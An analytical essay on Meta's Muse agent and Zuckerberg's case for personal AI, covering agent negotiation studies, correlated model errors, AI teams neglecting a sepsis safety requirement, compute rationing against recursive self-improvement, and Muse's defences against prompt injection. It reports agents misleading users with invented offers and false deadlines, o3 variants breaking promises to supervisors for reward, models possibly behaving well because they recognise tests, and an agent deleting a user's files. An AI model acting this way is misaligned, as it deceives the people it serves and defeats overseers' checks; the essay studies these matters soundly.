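The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. When the researchers paired different buyer models with the same weak seller, the average discount varied by at most 2.6 percentage points. It varied by up to 14.9 points when they paired different seller models with an equally weak buyer. If this still holds, giving every shopper a better agent will help little once shops have good agents too.

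Anthropic repeated the comparison with real people and real belongings in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude agents bought and sold things for 69 employees, who had $100 each, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In some versions of the market, some people had Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so users couldn't make up for a weaker model with better instructions. The finding suits Anthropic commercially because it charges more for more powerful models, but it agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found independently.

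An agent can also gain an advantage through speed rather than skill. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when a perfect search tool gave each customer's agent the three best matches, but did worse with ordinary search. All the models strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a good one. Customers' total gains also fell when their agents received 100 search results instead of 3, by 4% for GPT-4o and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

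Newer models may no longer do this. But as long as agents do, competition between restaurants rewards the fastest response over the best food, so agents can compete fiercely without their users getting the benefits competition is supposed to bring.

A loss of a few per cent on a purchase may not matter much, especially to someone who would never have haggled. In a lawsuit, a small gap between agents could matter much more, because the side with the slightly better argument may win the whole case. But many people now go to court without a lawyer, and a tenant with a free superintelligent lawyer might do better than today even if the landlord has a stronger one.

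*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents would be more troubling than existing inequalities, and adds that agents could protect people from online platforms' power over them. It mentions two proposed remedies: giving everyone the right to a basic agent, or giving agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability. The second might suit a marketplace, where people can refuse to trade, but it wouldn't help the tenant, because the landlord has no reason to choose a weaker agent.

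### Copies of the same model

Agents can check one another's mistakes only if they don't all make the same ones. Suppose an agent fails to spot a dishonest contract 10% of the time, and three people's agents all read it. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. Now suppose all three are copies of one model, and half of their mistakes come from a shared blind spot. Then all three miss it about 5% of the time, or fifty times as often. If Meta succeeds in supplying billions of people with agents, most of the agents checking one another will be copies of a few models.

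Zuckerberg hopes that several labs will build models with different values, which would reduce this problem. But models from different labs also make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one popular set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them. Distillation, which Zuckerberg wants the law to protect, could make models even more alike, because a model that learns from another's outputs can learn its mistakes.

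Copies may also keep quiet when they do notice a problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine copies, one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both requirements, so they had to choose between safety and money.

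Teams generally made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's gap was only 3 points, the smallest of the five. So tests of an agent working alone are a poor guide to how a group of its copies will behave, and a good group result on one task may not hold on another.

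The researchers traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who leave it to someone else to help in an emergency. An agent assigned to write one part of the program tended to work only on that part. Teams tested the finished program on patient data less often than single agents did. When they found a problem, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it or leave it to another agent. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing problems and fixing them accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence on the news task was weaker.

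Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Paliskara and colleagues likewise found that adding a lead agent improved the results of Claude teams that shared a computing budget.

These agents were colleagues with a common goal. Agents that serve rivals would have a stronger motive to look for one another's faults, and Zuckerberg could fairly say this is why he wants competition. But they would look for faults that hurt their own users, and the sepsis patients had no agent on the team. If two people's agents make a deal that harms a third person who doesn't know about it, both agents have done their jobs, and neither has a reason to object.

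### Would mass adoption prove alignment?

Zuckerberg's claim that mass adoption would prove alignment has some merit, because large numbers of users provide evidence that a laboratory can't. If people give their agents a billion tasks a day, a fault that occurs once in a million tasks will occur a thousand times a day. A company's testers might never see that fault, but somebody still has to recognize it when it happens in public use.

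In Project Deal, people often didn't notice when they had a worse agent. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one version of the mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. They rated deals made by the two models as almost equally fair. Haiku was less capable rather than disloyal, but a disloyal agent that secretly cost its user two or three dollars per deal would have been just as hard to notice.

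Agents sometimes mislead the people they work for. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In some, the agent could consult a user, played by another AI model. Agents with a user got 13.7% better results on average, but in 14.3% of negotiations they misled or pressured that user. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another gave its user two minutes to object to a deal, although the negotiation had no time limit.

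Agents that did this got neither better nor worse results than agents that didn't, so a user couldn't have detected it from the results. The simulated users saw only their agents' accounts of the negotiation. Real users might be able to read the full record, but avoiding that work is one of the main reasons to have an agent.

Even an agent with a perfect record might be behaving well for the wrong reason. During training, a grader, usually an automatic program, scores the model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave the same way.

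In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training and trained copies of each on invented documents. The documents for some copies stated that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the documents for others stated the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and choose between keeping the promise and finishing a programming task.

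A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. The experiment doesn't show how common this is in products, because these versions had no safety training and OpenAI never released them.

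A company will probably keep training its personal agent to do more of what users rate highly and come back for. An agent that only seeks approval will do as well by that measure as one that cares about its users' interests, and will win just as many customers. The two agents would behave differently when users can't judge the result, such as in a medical decision, a pension plan or a negotiation they never see. These are the cases where people would most like to rely on a superintelligent agent.

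So even if billions of users are satisfied with their agents, their satisfaction doesn't prove that the agents are aligned. Better evidence would come from testing agents in cases where what the user would approve of differs from what is good for the user, or from giving many agents the same task and comparing what they did. Højmark's method requires retraining the model, which outsiders can do if the weights are open but not if the company keeps them private. And if an agent runs in the fully private mode that Zuckerberg promises, not even Meta can read what it did, so researchers would have to rely on test accounts and on users who volunteer their records.

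## What happens when AI improves itself

Agents can restrain one another only while none is much stronger than the rest. Zuckerberg concedes that one could pull far ahead through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors in ever faster rounds. The Independent reported in *Meta warns its AI is showing signs of self-improving* that his 2025 letter called the self-improvement Meta was seeing "slow for now, but undeniable".

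Zuckerberg describes a dilemma in the essay. A lab that doesn't let its AI spend a lot of compute on improving itself will fall behind the labs that do. But an AI that worked on its own efficiency might "squeeze 100x or more intelligence out of each gigawatt" of electricity. It could then outweigh the rest of the world while running on a small share of the world's chips.

As a remedy, Zuckerberg hopes that several labs will reach self-improvement at around the same time. He also wants Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting the "significant majority" of that compute to people's own goals.

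Daly complains in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that Zuckerberg gives no mechanism, probability or timeline for the hundredfold gain. That's true, but a much smaller gain would be enough for a system with plenty of chips.

### Chips and intelligence

Suppose a self-improving system runs on a share *s* of the world's AI compute, and each of its chips does as much useful work as *m* chips elsewhere. Its share of the world's effective compute is then

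*sm* / (*sm* + 1 − *s*)

With 1% of the chips and a hundredfold advantage, the system has about 50% of the effective total, so Zuckerberg's example works. With 20% of the chips and the same advantage, it has about 96%. The system has more than half of the effective total when its advantage, *m*, exceeds (1 − *s*)/*s*, where *s* is its share of the chips. That threshold is 99-fold with 1% of the chips and fourfold with 20%.

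A lab that gave 20% of its compute to self-improvement and 80% to the public would satisfy most readings of "significant majority". But if every lab did this and the AI used its share four times as efficiently, people would no longer have a majority of effective compute. Zuckerberg wants people to direct most intelligence, but he tries to achieve this by dividing up compute. Dividing compute divides intelligence in the same proportion only if the chips that serve people run software about as good as the AI's own. To preserve people's majority, labs would have to keep the AI below about 9% of the world's chips if it were ten times as efficient, and just under 1% if it were a hundred times as efficient.

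Zuckerberg has a good reply, that a lab can use the better software for its customers too. Suppose a lab has 20% of the world's compute and uses 5 points for self-improvement and 15 for the public, and the better software makes all of it a hundred times as effective. The self-improving AI then has 24% of the world's effective compute, the lab's customers have 72%, and everyone who relies on other companies has 4%. People still have most of the effective compute, but 96% of the total is now on one company's machines, which conflicts with Zuckerberg's theory just as much as an AI majority would. Daly similarly objects that a handful of companies would end up building and keeping the overwhelming compute that nobody was supposed to control.

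Effective compute is also a crude measure of power. A system with 60% of it would still need money, machinery and people's cooperation, and somebody might be able to switch off its data centre. A system with 30% could be dangerous because it would act as a unit, while the other 70% would be spread across billions of people's everyday tasks, such as shopping and homework.

### How fast the software improves

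The size of *m* depends on how quickly AI software improves and how soon everyone else gets the improvements.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same ones. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of capability takes about a sixth as much compute as it did a year before. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on an older estimate of threefold a year.

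*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher figure, for how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. One reader objected that models such as Grok 3 and Llama inflate the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient software, so developers who matched them later looked unusually efficient.

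People did most of the research behind these estimates, but that has started to change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent months investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the investigation, summarizes the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI is probably most of the reason the faster pace has lasted.

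A model's capability depends on training compute as well as software. So if software is making capability grow twice as fast, Cotra reasons, the software itself must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. A sixfold annual gain would become 36-fold at twice the pace and 216-fold at three times the pace. This calculation is rough because it combines an estimate for the whole industry with one for a single lab, but it suggests that a hundredfold annual gain is worth taking seriously now.

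Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The acceleration may also have several causes. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

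Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a lab whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more of it. Once Tadepalli allows for that, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI made a lab's researchers ten times as productive and the lab added no compute, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast.

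If Tadepalli is right, Zuckerberg is right to ration compute, because a self-improving AI would still need chips to test its ideas. But a limit on the compute used in each training run would miss a lot. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits rapid algorithmic progress. Machine Heart's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) use so much of it.

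### How fast the gains spread

The best support for Zuckerberg's remedy is in a different part of his essay, published on Meta's website, where he discusses American leadership. He observes that innovations in AI are "quickly copied and absorbed within months", and that even a two-month lead is very valuable. If everyone else is never more than two months behind, *m* can't exceed two months' worth of progress.

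At sixfold progress a year, two months' worth is 6^(2/12), or about 1.35. A self-improving system with 20% of the world's compute would then have about 25% of the effective total. At a hundredfold a year, *m* is about 2.15 and the share is 35%. Longer delays change the picture quickly:

| How far everyone else is behind | Share of effective compute at sixfold progress a year | At hundredfold progress a year |
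|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 35% |
| 3 months | 28% | 44% |
| 6 months | 38% | 71% |
| 12 months | 60% | 96% |

The system needs a lead of about nine months over the others to get a majority at the slower pace, but only three and a half months at the faster one.

Open-weight models give some idea of the actual delay. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open release with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using different data, puts the usual delay at about 4.4 months.

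Those delays are close to the danger line. A system with 20% of the chips and hundredfold progress would have about 45% of the effective total if the rest of the world had only Kimi K3.1 Pro's level of efficiency. The system's share would be about 70% if the rest of the world had only Ergo's level.

Most of the world's compute runs closed models, though, and the leading closed labs are closer to one another in capability. Machine Heart reports that on Anthropic's own capability index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September. Anthropic tested its own models at their best settings and OpenAI's at the public ones, so the gap may be smaller.

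Other considerations suggest that these delays are underestimates. Labs have stronger models than the ones they release, so counting from a model's release understates their lead. A developer can also match a rival's score without matching its efficiency, by using more compute or by distilling the rival's model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that comparisons over long periods are unreliable because each benchmark suits the models of its own time.

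Copying could also become slower when it matters most. Distillation requires a model's outputs, and outsiders can't get those from an AI that works only on a lab's own research. Anthropic justified its redactions to METR as protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes it knows things its rivals haven't copied yet. But researchers change jobs, and rivals with similar AI may find the same methods themselves.

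Even when a method is widely known, large developers can benefit from it much more than small ones. The study described in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains it examined to two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A small developer that copied such a method would therefore remain less efficient than a large one.

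This dependence on scale also works against runaway self-improvement, because an AI that discovered such methods would need more and more chips to benefit from them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees but guesses that the effect is small. Davidson reasons that companies probably measure their progress every few months, and that their training runs don't grow enough in that time for scale to account for much of that progress.

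### Several labs at once

Zuckerberg hopes that several labs will reach self-improvement together, but faster progress could turn a small gap between them into a large one. Suppose two labs follow exactly the same path, with one always two months behind. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the leader is 1.35 times as efficient as the follower, and at a hundredfold a year it is 2.15 times as efficient. If self-improvement pushed the pace to ten-thousandfold a year, the leader would be 4.6 times as efficient, and 20% of the world's chips would give it a majority of the world's effective computing power.

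Self-improving AI could still endanger people even if no lab pulled ahead. Suppose five labs each ran a self-improving system on 4% of the world's chips, and each system was four times as efficient as the software that serves the public. Each system would have 10% of the world's effective computing power, and together they would have half. People's safety would then depend on the five systems continuing to compete with one another instead of with people. Zuckerberg recognizes this problem. He doubts that anyone can count on such systems to be benevolent, so he also wants the compute rule, which would have to work to keep people safe.

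### An AI with its own goals

Zuckerberg asserts that any AI that recursively improves itself is by definition pursuing its own goals. But an AI could spend years making training cheaper because its engineers told it to, while they kept deciding what to train. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which allows for self-improvement that people do oversee. Zuckerberg wants people to direct AI everywhere else, but he rules out this safer kind of self-improvement by definition, without giving an argument.

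He then says that an AI with its own goals is "not inherently harmful by itself" as long as the balance of power favours people. This has some merit, because an AI with odd goals but little power would pose little threat. Companies and governments also have goals that most people don't share, and other institutions mostly keep them in check.

The trouble with this condition is that an AI with goals of its own has a reason to shift the balance in its favour. More compute and better software help with almost any goal, and improving itself is a direct way to shift the balance. People therefore can't assume that the balance will stay fixed while the AI pursues its goals. Newton's question in Platformer, whether anyone can control the systems at all, is hardest to avoid here, and Aguirre wouldn't build such a system.

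Zuckerberg's safeguard is for labs to carefully observe the AI's objectives and their own ability to control them. That may get harder as models improve. Developers look for warning signs in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. According to Machine Heart, OpenAI has found that its newer models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes when asked to.

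Some evidence is also encouraging. Anthropic ran automated checks for misaligned behaviour on four recent models, and the strongest, Fable 5.2, behaved best. It scored 2.67, compared with 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5 (lower is better). But Fable 5.2 also scored highest for recognizing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognized the tests. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

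If a lab saw signs of harm, the coordination that Zuckerberg accepts in principle would have to happen quickly. At a hundredfold a year, a system's efficiency doubles about every 55 days. If the labs took two months to agree on a response, the system would by then be more than twice as efficient as when the signs appeared.

### Who would enforce the compute rule

Zuckerberg doesn't say who would check how labs divide their compute or what would happen to a lab that cheated. The review powers he promises Meta's board concern the release of models, so they wouldn't apply to a self-improving AI that never leaves the lab.

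Every lab would have a reason to break Zuckerberg's rule. By the formula in Tadepalli's article, a lab that raised its research compute from 20% to 60% of its total would speed up its software progress by about 64%. The rule even encourages this, because it lets labs give self-improvement enough compute "to remain competitive". If one lab goes to 60%, its competitors must do the same to remain competitive, which leaves less than half of their compute for the public. Labs can both remain competitive and reserve most of their compute for the public only if all serious competitors, including those in China, follow the rule.

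Dean and Larsen (2026) describe what checking might involve in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would keep a database of everything its chips did, recording the hours used, the type of work, the user, the model and the data. It would sort the work into research that makes AI more capable and everything else, then publish the totals for auditors to examine. In their example, a company that isn't pacing itself uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research. A company that is pacing itself uses 20% for that research and 51% to serve customers, which is roughly the division Zuckerberg has in mind.

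They don't think the basic version would be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to find loopholes, such as labeling an experiment as customer service. They argue that additional auditing could reduce the error to about 6%.

Even if every lab obeyed a limit on research compute, progress would slow only moderately. If a lab cut its research compute from 66% to 20% and its researchers stayed as productive as before, Tadepalli's formula implies that progress would continue at about 58% of its former pace. A hundredfold annual gain would become roughly fifteenfold, still well above the sixfold that Ho and colleagues estimated. The limit would also have to tighten over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the same point about treaties, noting that as algorithms improve, inspectors have to monitor more hardware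 to catch the training of an equally capable system.

Anthropic has outlined some ways to monitor AI that improves itself. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, how much of their AI research AI does, and how well people oversee their AI agents. It also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Existing law helps less. California's and New York's AI safety laws define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and most of this year's Claude models fall below it. Machine Heart reports that Anthropic has been asking legislators since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

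Labs also disagree about what to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that this would miss whatever the later training adds. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's index, 137 to 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan would rather track several measures together, including finished models' capabilities and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

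Another approach is to limit time instead of compute. Amodei has suggested a cooling-off period of several days before a lab uses a new internal model for capabilities research, to allow time for testing. On 30 November he also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If efficiency improves a hundredfold a year, stopping all research for ten days would leave a lab about 12% less efficient than it would otherwise have been, and stopping for six weeks would put it behind by a factor of 1.7. The actual loss would be smaller, because other research would continue. Zuckerberg is right that a lab that holds back loses ground, but a short delay for testing sets it back far less than his dilemma implies.

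## Meta's personal agent, Muse: who can see it and who steers it

Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026, four weeks after Zuckerberg published the essay. His argument assumes that such an agent adds to its user's power, and Muse is the first product that lets anyone test that assumption. To be useful, Muse needs access to much more than Facebook ever had. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026) lists email, calendars, finances, health data and smart-home apps. Anyone who can read all of that or influence what the agent does with it has some power over the user.

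### Buying a tent

Suppose a woman asks Muse to find and buy a family tent for less than $250. She can message it in the Muse app, on the web or in WhatsApp. Her request goes to a virtual machine (VM), software that behaves like a separate computer, in one of Meta's data centres. Each user has their own VM, with a browser, files and stored passwords. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) describes one with two virtual processors and about 8 gigabytes of memory, similar to a cheap laptop.

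The program that runs the agent is inside the VM, but the AI model can run elsewhere on Meta's computers. The program sends the model her request and anything else it needs, such as the dates of the camping trip. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that separate safety models inspect what goes to the main model and what comes back. The main model replies with a next step, such as searching a shop's website. The program carries out the step, sends back the result and repeats the process until it has found a tent.

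A separate system called Sentinel controls every connection Muse makes to the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Muse must ask before it buys anything. If the user agrees, the payment company Stripe issues a card number that works only once, so the shop never gets the real one. Muse can't see the user's card details or passwords either. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says users will get a complete record of what the agent has done and plans to do, and can tell it to forget things.

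Much of this design is a defence against prompt injection, in which somebody plants text on a web page or in an email to manipulate an agent that reads it. A page selling tents might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. In its safety report on the first Muse Spark, Meta acknowledged that the model, like many of its rivals, was susceptible to such attacks. Meta's engineers therefore assumed that some attacks would succeed and tried to limit the damage. Sentinel can stop the files from leaving even if Muse tries to send them. Sentinel's questions also reach the user without passing through the model, so a hijacked agent can't reword them.

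A trick that stays within the agent's permissions is harder to stop. Hidden text might lead Muse to rank a leaky tent as the best one available. Sentinel would then prompt the woman to approve a tent purchase from an ordinary shop, and she would have no reason to refuse.

If Muse asked about every click, users would soon approve everything without reading it. Meta's executives told Axios they were aware of this, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with less risky ones that the user has already authorized. Users can limit a permission to one task, one service or a period of time. Asking too rarely is also dangerous. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, described how OpenClaw, an agent from another developer, deleted files from her computer after she gave it access to her email.

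Unlike the simulated users in Pan and colleagues' negotiations, the woman can check her agent's account against the record of what Muse did. But if a better tent was on a page Muse never opened, she won't find it in that record.

### Testing and security

Meta's employees had been using Muse since early 2026. Sheasha writes that letting it run unattended with access to their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". He expects it to keep making mistakes, but fewer and less damaging ones. Meta pays outsiders up to $300,000 for reporting security problems, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

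In the weeks before the launch, Meta's engineers fixed several serious security flaws, at least one of which could have exposed sensitive company data, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). A person at Meta told Koebler that managers wanted the fixes made without delaying the launch, and that some of the protections were "half-baked". The same person said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Outside researchers have since found other security problems.

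This is one anonymous employee's account, and Koebler notes that such a rush isn't unusual before a big launch. But it complicates Zuckerberg's September claim that Meta had held Muse back for safety. Meta may well have delayed Muse earlier in the year and then refused to delay it again. A company with rivals has incentives both to make its product safe and to release it soon, and the second gets stronger as the launch date approaches.

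### What Meta can see

Zuckerberg promised a "fully private mode" in the essay, but Muse launched without one. Technical barriers keep other users out of the VM, but only a policy keeps Meta out. SiliconANGLE reports that David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta Superintelligence Labs, acknowledged that Meta could technically look inside.

A company can change its policy, an employee can break it, and a court can order the company to hand over data it is able to read. This weakens one of Zuckerberg's arguments, that private agents protect people against oppressive governments. Until the private mode exists, a government can try to get what a citizen has told their agent from Meta.

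By default, Meta can also train new models on what people ask its existing ones. Users can opt out, but most people leave default settings alone, so most conversations will probably remain available for training.

Meta says it does not share conversations with Muse, or data in the VM, with its advertising systems. That is a significant promise from an advertising company, but users could choose to connect Muse to Meta's other services to personalize their content and advertisements, Zuckerberg said on the October earnings call, according to a translation in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). The promise also doesn't cover data from shops, many of which already report purchases to Meta through its advertising tools and could report the tent purchase too.

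Meta's history makes it harder to accept a promise that nobody outside the company can check. In 2018 Meta acknowledged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users (Fortune, 2026). On 21 October 2026, the day Meta announced its first user numbers for Muse, the Associated Press reported that the company had been ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving people about privacy on Facebook.

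### How the private version would work

The end-to-end encryption that protects WhatsApp messages can't by itself make an AI service private. When two people exchange messages, their phones hold the keys, so WhatsApp's servers can't decrypt the text they pass along. But a model needs the unencrypted text to answer a message, so if the model runs on Meta's servers, those servers must be able to decrypt it.

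Cohere, an AI company that sells private hosting, explains in its *Confidential Computing Primer* that encryption normally protects data while it travels and while it sits on a disk, but not while a program is working on it. During that time the data is unencrypted in the computer's memory, and anyone with enough control over the machine can read it. Confidential computing uses special processors that keep the memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment.

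Meta already uses this method in WhatsApp. Meta (2025) introduced Private Processing so that people could have AI summarize their unread messages or suggest wording without letting the company read them. Muse Confidential VM, the private version of the agent, would apply the method to a whole virtual computer, which is a bigger job because Muse stores files and passwords, browses the web and works for weeks at a time.

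The user would hold the only key to the machine. Encryption alone isn't enough, however, because the software inside has to read the data and could secretly send a copy to Meta. So the user's phone must also check what software is running before it releases the key. All Systems Go!'s *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026) describes a similar check, which in simplified form works like this:

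1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip.
2. The user's phone, or a service that the user trusts, compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
3. If the two match, the phone or service releases the key that unlocks the user's files. If they don't, the files stay locked.

Even a small change to the software changes the fingerprint, so Meta couldn't secretly swap in a version that spies on the user. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the approved software is running, so someone independent must also check that the approved software doesn't spy. Meta plans to let selected security firms examine the source code, and to publish the finished programs with a log of versions.

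Some gaps would remain. Cohere's *Security Model* warns that attackers with physical access to the hardware may still extract data, and that data can leak through side effects such as how long a calculation takes. Meta would have that access because it runs the data centres. It could also see when a person's agent was busy and how much data it sent, and could switch the agent off. The model can run outside the user's VM, so it would need equivalent protection. Otherwise, Meta could read the questions when they reached the model.

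*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, argues that protections outsiders can audit offer stronger guarantees than policy alone, but counts software updates, appeals and incidents among the open challenges. Muse will need frequent updates, and somebody has to check each one. Safety filters could run inside the sealed machine, but if a user appealed a wrongful block, Meta's staff couldn't see why it happened unless the user showed them. They also couldn't see why an agent had harmed somebody if its user refused to cooperate.

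At the launch, Meta promised the Confidential VM for "later this year". Zuckerberg said in October that it would follow "soon", but Meta had apparently not released it by 5 December. Meta hasn't missed its deadline yet, but millions of people have already connected their accounts to the version that Meta can read. Someone who doesn't want to wait can run Muse Glimmer at home, although The Irish Times (2026) notes that it needs 24 to 32 gigabytes of available memory, more than many laptops have.

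### What Meta can change

Users set Muse's goals, decide which accounts it can reach, and choose whether it may only read their email or also send messages. They can also have it write its own connections to services that Meta doesn't support. This gives them much more control over Muse than Facebook users have over what appears in their feed.

But Meta chooses the model and how it behaves. Meta writes that its teams "design the principles that guide model behavior" and add further safeguards. For Muse, these include the models that inspect every exchange with the main model. Most users would probably want some of these limits, such as a refusal to help a stranger break into their accounts. Still, when the user and Meta disagree about what the agent should do, Meta's rules take priority.

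Meta can also change the model at any time. It released Muse Spark 1.3 six days before it launched the agent, and Alexandr Wang said the new version's improvements would help with personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). By the October call, Meta had also tried Muse Wonder in the agent. An update can improve millions of agents overnight, but it can also change which shops they prefer or how they summarize the news, and a user might never notice. Goertzel's comparison with owning a house in a company town fits this well.

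Zuckerberg told investors that Muse Wonder had improved answer quality, and that people used the agent more and were more likely to keep using it. Frequent use may mean Muse is helping people. But an agent that finds a good tent in two minutes gets less use than one that keeps suggesting camping equipment all week. If Meta chooses between versions by how much people use them, it may pick the second.

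### Who pays the agent

Muse carries no advertising, but Meta plans to make money from more than subscriptions. Osmonbekov reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) that Meta will charge businesses a fee when the agent helps them complete a sale. Shopping is already the most common use. More than a quarter of Muse users shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

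Suppose one shop sells the tent for $200 and pays Meta a 5% commission, while another sells the same tent for $190 and pays nothing. The woman would save $10 by buying from the second shop, but Meta would earn $10 if she bought from the first. An agent that served only her would choose the second shop.

If every shop paid the same commission rate, Meta would have no reason to prefer one shop to another. It would still earn more from expensive tents than from cheap ones, and nothing if Muse suggested borrowing a tent from a neighbour. A fixed fee for each sale would remove the reason to favour expensive tents, but Meta would still earn money only if the user bought one.

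Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, reports that Zuckerberg expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps, which he says already earn hundreds of dollars a year from each American user. To earn $300 a year from someone through a 5% commission alone, Meta would need that person to spend $6,000 a year through Muse, equivalent to 30 purchases of $200 each. Subscriptions would reduce the amount needed, but Meta would still benefit from every additional purchase.

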